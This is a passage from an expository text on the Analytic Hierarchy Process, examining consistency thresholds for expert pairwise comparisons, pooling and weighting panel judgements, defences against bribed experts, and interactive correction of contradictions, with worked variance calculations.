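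Ágoston and Csató (2026), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, show that the correct random index also depends on which comparisons are missing. In their example, an expert compares four items and answers a12 = 2, a23 = 4, a34 = 2 and a14 = 5, leaving out the other two pairs. The first three answers imply that item 1 is 16 times item 4, but the expert says 5. After the gaps are filled, CI is 0.0284. With the random index for a complete four-item matrix, CR would be 0.03 and the expert would pass easily. With the average index for two missing comparisons, 0.306, CR is 0.093 and the expert still passes. But when the two missing comparisons have no item in common, as here, the correct index is 0.265, so CR is 0.107 and the expert fails.

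Ágoston and Csató also find that the share of random matrices that pass Saaty's 10 per cent rule varies widely, even with the corrected random index. For five items, it is about 1.2 per cent with two missing comparisons and between 10 and 11 per cent with five. A limit of one tenth of the average random inconsistency therefore protects much less against random answers when the expert has answered fewer questions. They acknowledge that this might call the rule into question. They also suggest that software could use their thresholds to check the inconsistency after each answer, so that an expert who has mistyped a number or reversed a comparison can correct it immediately.

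## The case for pooling inconsistent judgements as they are

These limits apply to each expert separately, but an organisation that consults a panel acts on the panel's average answer. That average can be much more accurate than the individual answers, as it was for experts A and B.

People who favour pooling judgements as they are treat each comparison as a measurement and inconsistency as noise. Kułakowski and colleagues find the same idea in earlier statistical work by De Jong, by Genest and Rivest, and by Carriere and Finster. The usual remedy for noisy measurements is to take more of them, but a strict consistency limit leaves fewer. Many real respondents fail the 0.10 limit, so enforcing it can shrink a panel drastically and leave it unrepresentative of the people the organisation meant to consult.

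### How quickly independent errors cancel

The model of independent judgement errors makes it possible to calculate how much a panel gains. From one expert's complete matrix, the row geometric mean estimates the ratio between items i and j as

ln(w_i/w_j) = (1/n) × [2 ln a_ij + Σ_k (ln a_ik + ln a_kj)]

where k runs over the other n − 2 items. The direct answer counts twice because a_ij appears in row i and its reciprocal appears in row j. Each of the other items adds an indirect estimate, made up of two answers, which counts once.

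The variances of independent errors add up. The direct answer contributes 2² × σ² = 4σ², and each indirect estimate contributes 2σ², so the bracket has a variance of 4σ² + 2(n − 2)σ² = 2nσ². Dividing by n² gives 2σ²/n for one expert. Pooling m experts by the geometric mean averages m such estimates, which divides the variance by m:

Variance of the estimated log ratio = 2σ²/(nm)

*Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) derives a version for any pattern of comparisons. The errors must be independent, average zero and have the same variance, but they need not be normally distributed.

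Suppose σ is 0.5 and there are five items. A single answer is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.65 (e^0.5). One expert's estimated ratio has a variance of 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.1 and a typical error factor of 1.37. With ten experts, the variance is 0.01 and the error factor is 1.11. With a hundred experts, the error factor is 1.03. The standard deviation falls with the square root of the panel size, so halving it takes four times as many experts.

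The formula also gives a reason to ask the redundant questions that expose contradictions. Suppose four experts have time for 40 answers in total about five items. If each expert completes the full matrix, the variance of any log ratio is 0.1σ². If they compare only neighbouring items in a chain, with ten answers for each link, there are no loops of comparisons to expose an inconsistency, but the variance of the log ratio between the first and last items is four times as high, at 0.4σ². Singh and colleagues compare six designs with the same total number of comparisons and find the complete matrix the most precise and the chain the least.

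The formula does not depend on how consistent the individual matrices are. If the errors are normally distributed, the part of an expert's error that causes inconsistency is also statistically independent of the part that affects the weights. Among equally skilled experts, passing a consistency check is then due to chance, and the weights of those who pass are on average no more accurate than the weights of those who fail.

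If 20 experts compare five items with a σ of 0.8, their answers are typically off by a factor of 2.2, and about three quarters of the experts will fail Saaty's limit. Pooling all 20 gives weights with a typical error factor of 1.12. Keeping only the five or so who pass raises the factor to 1.25, which doubles the error. This result depends on the experts being equally noisy. If some are much noisier than others, inconsistency helps to identify them, which is the reason for giving experts unequal weight.

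An organisation may also need only the ranking. Kułakowski and colleagues point out that highly inconsistent answers can still give the right order for clearly separated items, while nearly equal items may be hard to rank even when the answers are fairly consistent. An expert with a σ of 0.8 who compares five items has a 91 per cent chance of correctly ordering two items whose true ratio is 2. An expert with a σ of 0.3, who would almost always pass Saaty's limit, has only a 69 per cent chance if the true ratio is 1.1.

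Saaty eventually took a different view of how many judges are needed. In *How Many Judges Should There Be in a Group?*, Saaty and Özdemir (2015) argue that one experienced judge can be enough, and that adding less knowledgeable people makes the result less accurate. They write that a landlocked country is unlikely to have anyone who knows about building ships, however large its population.

The variance formula shows when they are right. A very good expert with a σ of 0.2 who compares five items has a variance of 0.016, while an ordinary expert with a σ of 0.5 has a variance of 0.1. Pooling the two with equal weight gives a variance of 0.029, which falls below 0.016 only once five ordinary experts have joined. Seven ordinary experts can also match the good one on their own. Dilution is therefore a danger in a small panel, but enough additional members can make up for their lower skill if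 their errors are independent and they have some knowledge of the subject, which was missing in the shipbuilding example.

Saaty and Özdemir also recommend a maximum of seven or eight judges. They argue that the most inconsistent member is easiest to identify in a group of about seven, and that the others can then try to persuade that person. They also cite a statistical model in which seven is the best size for a jury that has to be unanimous. Both arguments concern groups that deliberate until they agree, so neither is a reason to stop at seven when the analyst averages independent answers. Saaty and Özdemir themselves accept ordinary statistical sampling for questions of pure preference, where no answer can be mistaken, but not for questions of importance or likelihood, which they think require expertise.

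### Errors that the experts share

Averaging only removes errors that differ between experts. Suppose every member of the panel overrates item 1 by 20 per cent relative to everything else. This adds ln 1.2, or 0.18, to every estimate of the log ratio between item 1 and another item. The mean squared error is then the square of this bias plus the variance:

Mean squared error = 0.18² + 2σ²/(nm)

With σ = 0.5 and five items, the typical error factors are as follows:

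| Experts | Independent errors only | With a shared bias of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Noise and bias contribute equally to the error when there are three experts. With more experts, most of the error comes from the bias, and even a thousand experts could not bring the factor below 1.20.

Pooling also helps less when experts share some of their errors, as they tend to when they trained at the same institutions or rely on the same data. If a fifth of each expert's error variance comes from a common source, ten experts are only as accurate as 3.6 independent ones, and a panel of any size is no more accurate than five independent experts.

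This is a serious limitation of pooling, but not a reason to require consistency first, because a consistency check cannot detect this kind of bias either.

Some shared errors do make the pooled matrix inconsistent. For example, if the true ratios are 3, 5 and 15, otherwise perfect judges who use Saaty's scale, which stops at 9, will all answer 3, 5 and 9. Their pooled matrix would have a CR of about 0.025 however many judges there were, because they all contradict themselves in the same way. In a large panel, independent errors mostly average out, so any inconsistency left in the pooled matrix is a sign of an error that many members share.

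### How inconsistent a pooled matrix can be

If every expert is acceptably consistent, the pooled matrix is too, at least by Saaty's consistency index (CI). Brunelli and Fedrizzi recount the history of the proof. In 2000 Xu published a purported proof that the CI of the pooled matrix never exceeds that of the least consistent expert. R. Lin and colleagues showed in 2008 that the proof was invalid, which left the result a conjecture until Liu and colleagues proved it in 2012. In the same year Grošelj and Zadnik Stirn pointed out that Elsner, Johnson and Dias da Silva had already solved a more general problem in 1988.

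The 1988 result is that if an analyst merges several positive matrices by a weighted geometric mean, the largest eigenvalue (λmax) of the merged matrix is at most the weighted geometric mean of the originals' largest eigenvalues. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, and CI increases linearly with λmax. Brunelli and Fedrizzi therefore conclude that the CI of the pooled matrix cannot exceed the average CI of the members, which is a stronger statement than Xu's.

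The reason is easier to see for GCI, which is proportional to the sum of (ln a12 + ln a23 − ln a13)² over all triangles of items. When the analyst pools the matrices, the expression in brackets becomes the average of the members' values for each triangle. The square of an average equals the average of the squares minus the variance, so the pooled GCI is lower than the members' average GCI by an amount proportional to the variance of their values, summed over the triangles. The contradictions of experts A and B cancelled completely because they were equal and opposite. If a hundred experts all gave the same answers as A, nothing would cancel and the pooled CR would still be 0.19.

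Whether pooling improves consistency also depends on the measure. Brunelli and Fedrizzi prove that the pooled matrix is no more inconsistent than the experts' average when inconsistency is measured by CI, GCI or the indices of Peláez and Lamata and of Cavallo and D'Apuzzo. With Koczkodaj's K, the pooled matrix is only guaranteed to be no more inconsistent than the least consistent expert's. In their example, one expert's answers are perfectly consistent, with a K of 0, and the other's are circular, with a K of almost 1. The pooled matrix has a K of 0.96, far above the average of 0.5, because K is close to 1 for any very large contradiction.

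Four other indices satisfy neither bound. One is Barzilai's relative error, which measures the contradiction in a matrix as a share of the total strength of its judgements. Brunelli and Fedrizzi give an example in which one expert answers a12 = 4, a23 = 1 and a13 = 1, and another answers 2, 7 and 1 for the same comparisons. Their relative errors are 0.33 and 0.54, but that of the pooled matrix is 0.67. The experts' strongest preferences are on different pairs, so averaging reduces the total strength of their judgements more than it reduces the contradictions.

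None of these indices has a lower bound, and Brunelli and Fedrizzi prove that no index can have one if it reserves a single value for full consistency. If one expert's matrix is inconsistent and a second expert reverses every judgement in it, each entry a_ij is pooled with its reciprocal, and their geometric mean is 1. The pooled matrix therefore consists entirely of ones and is perfectly consistent, although neither expert is.

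Their illustration uses the circular judgements already mentioned, with 9 as the strength of every preference:

| | a12 | a23 | a13 | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1/9 | 1/9 | 9 | 6.1 |
| Second expert | 9 | 9 | 1/9 | 6.1 |
| Pooled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each expert's answers are about six times as inconsistent as the average set of random answers. Brunelli and Fedrizzi find the result somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that experts who negotiate and bring their judgements closer together may become more consistent.

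In *An experiment on the consistency of aggregated comparison matrices in AHP*, Aull-Hyde, Erdogan and Duke (2006) used a Monte Carlo simulation to study how large a panel has to be before its pooled matrix is acceptably consistent. The simulation generated many sets of matrices and merged each set by the geometric mean. They found that a large enough panel guarantees an acceptable pooled matrix, whatever the consistency of its members. They determined a threshold panel size for each number of items and concluded that group consistency is a "non-issue" above that size.

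The error model explains why such thresholds exist and gives a rough idea of their size. Averaging m independent matrices divides the error variance of each entry by m, so the pooled GCI is σ²/m on average. The most demanding case is a panel that answers completely at random. If every value on Saaty's scale is equally likely, the logarithm of an answer has a variance of 2.63, which corresponds to a σ of 1.62 and an error factor of about 5. The pooled GCI of a random panel therefore averages 2.63/m. Comparing it with the GCI limits that correspond to Saaty's 0.10, and treating the averaged errors as normally distributed, gives these approximate sizes:

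| Items | Panel size at which the average random panel passes | Panel size at which 95% of random panels pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 | 8 | 11 |

Panels that compare few items need more members because their results average over fewer independent checks and so vary more from one panel to the next. Panels whose members answer with some care can be much smaller. If σ is 1 and there are five items, only about one expert in ten meets Saaty's limit alone, but the pooled matrix of six such experts meets it 95 per cent of the time.

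The word "guarantees" is too strong. A large panel does not become consistent if its members make the same contradictions, as the example of a hundred copies of A shows. The thresholds apply only when the contradictions are independent. A deeper problem is that the panels in the table know nothing at all.

### Panels that answer at random

The main objection to accepting a pooled matrix because it is consistent is that random answers can also produce a consistent matrix. If a hundred people pick answers from Saaty's scale at random, high and low answers are equally likely, so every pooled ratio tends towards 1. The pooled matrix is almost perfectly consistent and gives all items almost equal weights, but these weights contain no information.

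Pet-Edwards, Armacost and Nayani (1996), in *Exploratory Analysis of Mean Group Random Indices and Consistency*, had noticed in practice that larger groups generally seemed more consistent, which they attributed to averaging rather than greater wisdom. Studies often reported the group CR calculated by the Expert Choice software, which compared the group's pooled matrix with one person's random answers. Pet-Edwards and colleagues thought the fair comparison was with the pooled matrix of a same-sized group answering at random.

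They therefore calculated random indices for groups. For each combination of 3 to 9 items and 14 panel sizes from 1 to 100, they followed the usual procedure for the random index, but merged one random matrix per member by the geometric mean before calculating CI. They repeated this 1,000 times and took the average. Some of their results are:

| Panel size | 3 items | 5 items | 7 items | 9 items |
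|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 1.115 | 1.359 | 1.436 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.212 | 0.232 |
| 7 | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.110 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

Saaty's rule accepts a CI of up to a tenth of the value in the first row. For every number of items, the average random panel of seven just misses that limit and the average random panel of ten meets it. An ordinary CR below 0.10 is therefore almost no evidence that the judgements of a panel of ten or more are better than random.

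Pet-Edwards and colleagues suggest dividing the pooled CI by the random index for a group of that size. Five people comparing six items would then need a CI below about 0.02, instead of 0.12, to meet the 10 per cent rule. Researchers made a similar correction for incomplete matrices. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* describes an experiment in which CR seems to stay below 0.1 throughout if the analyst does not adjust the index for missing answers.

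In the simulation by Pet-Edwards and colleagues, the group index falls roughly in inverse proportion to panel size, not exponentially as they say. For five items, it falls from 0.082 with ten people to 0.008 with a hundred. Their fitted exponential curve implies an index of only 0.20 for a single respondent, but their simulation gave 1.11. The error model predicts an inverse relationship, with an index of about 2.63 × (n − 2)/(2nm) for n items and m people, which closely matches their results for panels of ten or more. An analyst can use this formula for panel sizes that the simulation did not cover.

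The corrected ratio measures how noisy the individual members are, so it does not improve as the panel grows. The pooled inconsistency is proportional to σ²/m for a real panel and to 2.63/m for a random panel. Dividing the first by the second cancels m and leaves a ratio of about σ²/2.63.

In the earlier example, 20 experts with a σ of 0.8 compare five items. Their pooled matrix has an ordinary CR of about 0.01 but a corrected ratio of about 0.24, so it fails the 10 per cent rule badly, even though the typical error in the pooled weights is only 12 per cent. A thousand such experts would fail just as badly, with a typical error of less than 2 per cent. The corrected ratio is a reasonable test of whether a panel was answering at random, and 0.24 is far from the 1 that random answers would give. But using it as a limit on which results to accept would reject results that are accurate because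 they pool many experts' judgements.

The analyst can also recognise a random panel more directly, by looking at the pooled weights. If a hundred people answer at random about five items, two pooled weights will typically differ by about 11 per cent. A pooled ratio of 3 would be more than ten standard deviations from what chance produces, so somebody on the panel must have been responding to the items. When the pooled weights are nearly equal, the analyst can look at the individual answers. Careful experts who consider two items equal will mostly give answers near 1, while random answers typically differ from 1 by a factor of 5 in either direction.

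The objection therefore defeats only one of the two arguments for pooling. A consistent pooled matrix is not evidence that the weights are right, and it is misleading to call consistency a non-issue above a certain panel size if that implies otherwise. The argument from the variance formula still stands, because it doesn't depend on the pooled matrix being consistent. It assumes that each expert's answers scatter around the true ratio, which random answers do not.

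### Noise and empty answers

The variance argument implies that a larger panel can tolerate noisier members. To reach a given accuracy with a given number of items, σ²/m must stay below a fixed value, so the acceptable σ² grows in proportion to the panel size m. Rutka and Smarzewski do the opposite. They make the limit on individual inconsistency stricter as the panel grows, so that the expected number of random respondents who pass stays below one.

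The two arguments concern different people, noisy experts and random respondents. Noisy experts know something about the items but express it imprecisely, so their errors average out. Random respondents' answers contain no information about the items. On a logarithmic scale these answers average zero, which means a ratio of 1, so they pull the pooled weights towards equality. If a quarter of the panel answers at random and the rest are right on average, true weights of 4:2:1 become 4^0.75 : 2^0.75 : 1, or about 2.8:1.7:1. Adding members in the same proportions does not remove this bias, so the analyst has to find the random respondents before pooling.

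How much random respondents distort a pooled judgement depends on their share of the panel, not their number. One in a panel of ten turns a true ratio of 4 into about 3.5, while one in a panel of a hundred turns it into about 3.9. A fixed inconsistency limit lets through the same fraction of random respondents whatever the panel's size, so their share stays roughly constant. Rutka and Smarzewski's stricter limits for large panels make sense if one random respondent's answers could do harm by themselves, for example because the organisation will publish or act on each expert's answers separately. When the answers are only averaged, the stricter limits exclude many careful experts to remove random respondents, each of whom has less effect in a larger panel anyway.

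An analyst who wants to exclude random respondents can use a much more lenient limit than Saaty's. With seven items, a GCI limit of 1.3, about three and a half times the usual value, would exclude about 95 per cent of random respondents. It would keep about 99 per cent of experts with a σ of 0.8, most of whom fail the usual test. With three items, no limit separates random respondents from these experts well.

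## The case for weighting experts by their inconsistency

A consistency limit gives full influence to an expert who barely passes and none to one who barely fails. Pooling everyone equally gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Weighting is a compromise that keeps every expert but gives the noisier ones less influence. The weighted geometric mean already allows for this because it raises each expert's judgements to a power chosen by the analyst, though the difficulty is choosing those powers well.

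### Weights from a regression

Kułakowski and colleagues get the powers from their regression model, in which expert t's errors have variance σ_t². The regression multiplies that expert's squared residuals by 1/σ_t², so an expert whose σ is three times another's has a ninth of the influence. If every expert completes the full matrix, the result is the same as a weighted geometric mean with powers proportional to 1/σ_t².

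The inverse variance is the best choice if the errors are independent and average zero. Let r_t be the weight of expert t, with the weights summing to 1. For n items, the pooled estimate of a log ratio has a variance of

(2/n) × Σ r_t² σ_t²

Shifting a little weight from one expert to another changes this sum unless r_t × σ_t² is the same for both. At the minimum, this product must therefore be the same for every expert, so r_t is proportional to 1/σ_t². The variance is then 2/(n × Σ 1/σ_t²). Every expert increases the denominator, so with ideal weights even a very noisy expert lowers the variance slightly.

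The experts don't have to answer the same questions. Kułakowski and colleagues allow some items to have weights the analyst already knows, called reference values. The regression works as long as the panel's combined comparisons link every other item to one of these, even if no single expert's comparisons do. They still advise asking each expert at least one redundant question, because an expert's variance can't be estimated without redundancy.

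The regression also gives the probability that two items are in the right order. In Kułakowski and colleagues' example, three of the seven items have known weights, and an expert makes 11 comparisons to determine the other four, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. The estimated σ is 0.55, so a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.7.

Item 2 has 3.6 times the weight of item 1. The logarithms of their weights differ by 1.28, with a standard error of 0.37, and the probability that item 2 has the greater weight is 0.9946. Items 5 and 6 have weights of 0.187 and 0.176, and the probability that they are in the right order is only 0.5818. Rejecting the whole matrix would discard a nearly certain ranking of items 1 and 2. Kułakowski and colleagues suggest declaring a tie when the order of two neighbouring items is too uncertain. With a threshold of 0.75, items 5 and 6 tie, and so do items 2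 and 3.

### When a noisy expert helps

Suppose two experts compare five items, one with a σ of 0.3 and the other with a σ of 0.9. The careful expert's answers are typically off by a factor of 1.35 and the noisy expert's by a factor of 2.5. The analyst has three options:

| Method | Careful expert's weight | Noisy expert's weight | Variance of a log ratio | Typical error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
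| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 1.35 |
| Exclude the noisy expert | 1 | 0 | 0.036 | 1.21 |
| Optimal weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 1.20 |

Equal weighting is the worst, with two and a half times the variance of using the careful expert alone. Optimal weighting is barely better than excluding the noisy expert. Applying Saaty's limit would usually do almost as well here, because the careful expert nearly always passes and the noisy one fails about five times in six.

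Excluding the noisy experts loses more accuracy when they are in the majority. With one careful expert and nine noisy ones, keeping only the careful expert gives an error factor of 1.21. Weighting all ten equally is slightly better, at 1.19, and optimal weighting reduces the factor to 1.14, which corresponds to half the variance of the careful expert alone.

A simple rule tells the analyst when an extra expert improves an equally weighted panel. Let the panel have m members whose errors have variance σ², and let the newcomer's errors have variance τ². Leaving out the common factor 2/n, the variance is σ²/m before the newcomer joins and (mσ² + τ²)/(m + 1)² afterwards. The newcomer helps if

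(mσ² + τ²)/(m + 1)² < σ²/m

Multiplying out gives mτ² < (2m + 1)σ², or

τ² < (2 + 1/m)σ²

A single expert therefore gains from a partner with up to three times the variance (1.73 times the σ). In a large panel, the limit falls to twice the variance (1.41 times the σ). The noisy expert in the table has nine times the careful expert's variance, far above both limits.

The limit is slightly stricter for large panels, but exceeding it raises their variance less. If each member has a σ of 0.5 and the newcomer has a τ of 1, the variance rises by 25 per cent when the panel has one member, 9 per cent when it has 20 and 2 per cent when it has 100. Several newcomers together can reduce the variance even when one alone would raise it. For k newcomers joining m members, the condition becomes τ² < (2 + k/m)σ², which is why the very good expert in the earlier example gained from pooling only once five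 ordinary experts had joined.

### Estimating the variances

All of this assumes the analyst knows how noisy each expert is. In practice, the only evidence is usually the expert's own contradictions, and a comparison matrix for n items has only (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom for measuring them, which is six when n = 5.

If the errors are normally distributed, the estimated error variance for an expert who compares five items will fall between 0.21 and 2.4 times the true value 95 per cent of the time. With four items, the range is 0.07 to 3.1. So one expert can look ten times as reliable as another who is equally skilled.

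Weights based on such estimates can make the result much less precise. In a large panel of equally skilled experts, the ideal weights are equal, and weighting by estimated variances instead multiplies the variance of the result by (ν − 2)/(ν − 4), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom per expert. This factor is 2 for five items, which is as bad as discarding half the panel at random, 1.33 for six and 1.18 for seven. For four items the loss keeps growing with the size of the panel, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone who is almost perfectly consistent by luck and receives much of the weight.

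When the experts really do differ, the gain can outweigh this loss. Take a large panel in which half the members have a σ of 0.3 and half a σ of 0.9. Relative to the variance that ideal weights would give, the results are approximately:

| Method | Five items | Seven items |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weights from estimated variances | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Equal weights for those who meet the GCI limit | 2.0 | 1.4 |
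| Equal weights for everyone | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With five items, weighting is no better than the crude limit it is supposed to replace. With seven, it is somewhat better, and both methods are much better than ignoring differences in the experts' consistency.

The analyst can improve the variance estimates by combining each expert's answers across criteria, since AHP studies often ask the same people to fill in a matrix for each one. If an expert is about equally noisy throughout, five matrices of five items provide 30 degrees of freedom instead of the six from one matrix. The analyst can also move each estimated variance part of the way towards the panel's average, which prevents an expert who looks consistent by chance from dominating. One redundant question, the minimum needed to estimate the variance, is not enough, because an estimate with one degree of freedom is nearly useless as a weight.

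### Experts who are consistently wrong

The residuals measure only an expert's consistency, although Kułakowski and colleagues describe an expert with a low variance as "more confident". Expert C is perfectly consistent, so C has an estimated variance of zero and gets infinite weight. The pooled result is C's 8:2:1, as if the analyst had excluded A and B.

Less extreme cases are probably more common. Suppose that each expert makes random errors and also misjudges each item by a fixed factor, as C does with plot 1. There are five items. The first expert has a σ of 0.3 and item errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a log ratio a variance of 0.536. The second has a σ of 0.9 and item errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is more accurate, with a variance of 0.404. Weighting by 1/σ² gives the first expert nine tenths of the weight. The pooled variance is then 0.438, compared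 with 0.235 for equal weights.

Weighting by consistency gives the more consistent expert too much weight, even if both experts have item errors of the same size. With item errors of 0.3 each, the best weights are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. An analyst who suspects that some errors are consistent should therefore keep the weights closer to equal than those the formula gives.

Reference values are a better remedy where they exist. Suppose the analyst knows that plots 1 and 3 have areas of 4 and 1, and only needs the area of plot 2. C says that plot 1 is four times the size of plot 2, which implies an area of 1 for plot 2, and that plot 2 is twice the size of plot 3, which implies an area of 2. C's answers now contradict the known areas. A's answers imply areas of 4 and 2, and B's imply 1 and 2. All three experts have the same estimated σ of 0.49, so they get equal weights, and the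 pooled area is 1.78, fairly close to the true value of 2. With reference values, a consistency test also partly tests accuracy, but such references are hard to find when the items are goals or values.

### Weighting to resist manipulation

An expert may also be dishonest. *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) proposes two ways to reduce the influence of experts who try to rig the result. One gives less weight to experts whose priorities are far from the group's. The other gives less weight to experts who are more inconsistent than average. A third scheme averages the two sets of weights.

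Lying consistently takes effort, so Kułakowski and colleagues expect insincere answers to be less consistent than honest ones if there are many items, the questions come in random order, and the expert has little time and no chance to study the items beforehand. They also quote Ernest Forman's warning that "it is possible to be perfectly consistent but consistently wrong."

In one example, six honest experts compare four alternatives and prefer the first to the second by 0.369 to 0.307. A dishonest organiser then adds two experts who lobby for the second alternative, and it wins by 0.335 to 0.266. The distance scheme gives the expert closest to the group five times the weight of the one furthest away, which puts the first alternative back in the lead by 0.327 to 0.317.

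In the inconsistency scheme, the analyst judges the relative credibility of the most consistent, the average and the least consistent experts, and interpolates for the rest. The honest experts have CIs between 0.003 and 0.015, while the two lobbyists have CIs of about 0.05. Each lobbyist therefore gets about 3 per cent of the weight, and the first alternative wins by 0.339 to 0.314. An ordinary consistency check would have missed the lobbyists, because a CI of 0.05 for four items means a CR of only about 0.06. However, neither scheme restores the honest panel's clear margin, since the lobbyists keep some influence.

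Kułakowski and colleagues also simulated 4,000 panels of 20 experts who compared five to seven items. A briber corrupts the strongest supporters of the leading item, one after another, until the runner-up wins. Each bribed expert rates the runner-up nine times as important as every other item, and the leader a ninth as important as every other item. One to three bribes were usually enough. For panels with an average CI of up to 0.1, the schemes performed as follows:

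| Scheme | Restored the original winner | Left an honest panel's ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the group | 89% | 92% |
| Inconsistency | 85% | 94% |
| Average of the two | 88% | 95% |

The simulated bribery is easy to detect because the bribed expert's other answers imply that the runner-up is 81 times as important as the leader, while the expert's direct comparison of the two puts the ratio at nine. A cleverer expert could rate the runner-up 9, the leader 1 and everything else 3. The resulting comparisons would be perfectly consistent and stay within Saaty's scale, so the inconsistency scheme would raise this expert's weight. The distance scheme is harder to fool, but it would also penalise an honest expert who is right when most of the panel is wrong.

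The last column of the table shows that the schemes change 5 to 8 per cent of rankings even when no expert is cheating. Kułakowski and colleagues compared the new rankings with the unweighted ones, not with the true weights from which the simulation started, so the results don't directly show whether the changes were improvements. They were probably for the worse, because all 20 experts on a simulated panel had errors of the same typical size, and differences in their consistency were therefore largely luck. The schemes are worth using only where manipulation is a realistic risk.

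### Scoring experts on consistency and agreement

Other methods also combine consistency with closeness to the group, but without assuming that anyone is dishonest. *Multi-Model Assessing and Visualizing Consistency and Compatibility of Experts in Group Decision-Making* (2024) applies one to 12 experts who compared seven measures for reducing drought risk in a Serbian wetland. Each expert gets four scores:

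- CR.
- The Euclidean distance between the expert's answers and the ratios of the weights derived from them.
- The total difference between the expert's weights and the group's.
- The correlation between the expert's ranking and the group's.

A statistical procedure called CRITIC weights each score using the correlations between the scores. Consistency received 49 per cent of the weight and agreement with the group 51 per cent. A second procedure, TOPSIS, ranks the experts by how close they are to an imaginary expert with the best value on every score and how far they are from one with the worst.

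The 12 experts' CRs ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only five met the 0.10 limit. Expert 11, the most consistent, ranked first, while experts 7, 8 and 9 ranked last. The organiser can use the ranking to form subgroups or exclude people from later rounds. The paper also mentions giving outliers a low weight, but elsewhere advises against weighting decision makers because the weights are open to challenge.

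The ranking depends partly on the procedure. Expert 2 is not among the top five under TOPSIS, but comes second under the Borda count, which adds up each expert's ranks on the four scores. The paper also does not measure accuracy, so neither ranking shows whether the highest-ranked experts were right. Experts earn half of the score by agreeing with a group average that includes the experts whose competence is in question.

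Tsyganok, Kadenko and colleagues (2017), in *A Method with Feedback for Aggregation of Group Incomplete Pair-Wise Comparisons*, build similar ideas into the pooling itself. They derive a consistent matrix from each spanning tree of an expert's answers and compare it with the original matrix of every panel member, including the expert's own. If D is the sum of the absolute differences between two such matrices, the weight of the comparison is

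R = (c_k × c_l × s_k × s_l)/ln(D + e)

Here c_k and c_l are the two experts' general competence, which the organiser assesses beforehand. The s terms depend on the scales the experts chose. An expert who feels sure of a comparison can use a scale with up to nine grades, and one who is less sure can use a coarser one. A scale of N grades counts as log₂ N, so nine grades count twice as much as three.

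Experts gain weight for consistency if the tree's matrix is compared with their own answers, and for agreement if it is compared with other people's. The logarithm keeps the penalty mild. The divisor is 1 when two matrices are identical and only 4.6 when their entries differ by a total of 100. One lucky expert is therefore less likely to dominate than with 1/σ² weights. But the formula doesn't come from a model of error, so there is no reason to think its weights are close to the best ones.

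### When the panel is large enough to ignore competence

Assessing experts' competence takes time and may not be worth the effort for a large panel. Tsyganok, Kadenko and Andriichuk (2012), in *Significance of expert competence consideration in group decision making using AHP*, looked for the panel size at which competence stops mattering. Earlier studies of direct estimates of a single object had put this size at about 30 experts, if the organiser can accept errors of up to 20 per cent.

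In the simulation described in the conference version of the paper, Tsyganok and colleagues chose true weights for three to nine items and calculated the true ratios. They produced each simulated expert's answers by multiplying or dividing each true ratio by a random factor, which was below 2 about 95 per cent of the time, and rounding the result to Saaty's scale. Each expert also received a competence score, drawn at random with all values equally likely. They pooled the experts' matrices twice, once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to competence, and recorded the largest relative difference between the two sets of results. They repeated this 200 times for each setting, with panels of 3 to 200 experts.

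The difference fell below 5 per cent at about 50 experts. Tsyganok and colleagues conclude that the organiser can ignore differences in competence in panels of that size or larger, but must take them into account in small groups.

The simulation doesn't quite support this. The competence scores are unrelated to the size of the experts' errors, so a "competent" expert is no more accurate than an incompetent one. The simulation measures how much random weights change the average, not which average is closer to the truth. For small panels, it shows that the choice of weights matters, but not that using the competence scores improves the result. With these simulated experts, equal weights would be more accurate at every panel size.

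The variance formula gives better support for the same practical advice. In the earlier example, half the panel has a σ of 0.3 and half a σ of 0.9, and the experts compare five items. With ten experts, equal weights give a typical error factor of 1.14 and ideal weights give 1.08. With 50 experts, the factors are 1.06 and 1.04. The variance is still 2.8 times as high with equal weights, but both errors are so small that few decisions would depend on the difference. Weights the analyst has to estimate from five-item matrices would reduce the error even less.

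## How feedback and dialogue raise consistency

Pooling and weighting both treat an expert's answers as final, but the expert is usually still available and knows things that can't be calculated from the matrix. A contradiction may come from a typing error, a misread question or real uncertainty about how two items compare. Oletsky's *On Constructing Adjustable Procedures for Enhancing Consistency of Pairwise Comparisons* adds deliberate manipulation as another possible cause. Each cause needs a different remedy, and it is rarely possible to identify the cause from the numbers alone.

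*Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives an example with five items. The expert judges item b to be twice as important as item a, and equal to item e. Item e should therefore be twice as important as item a, but the expert rates item a four times as important as item e. The matrix still passes Saaty's check, with a CR of 0.07. Item a ranks first with a weight of 0.341, against 0.313 for item b, even though the expert judged item b to be twice as important.

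The expert can resolve the contradiction by changing any one of the three answers to fit the other two. The row geometric mean then gives these weights:

| Comparison the expert corrects | Old answer | New answer | Weight of a | Weight of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a with e | 4 | 1/2 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| b with e | 1 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| a with b | 1/2 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The winner depends on which answer was the slip, and the expert is the only person who can say.

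### Repairing, questioning and comparing

An analyst who wants more consistent answers can let software repair the numbers, show experts their own contradictions, or show them what the rest of the panel thinks.

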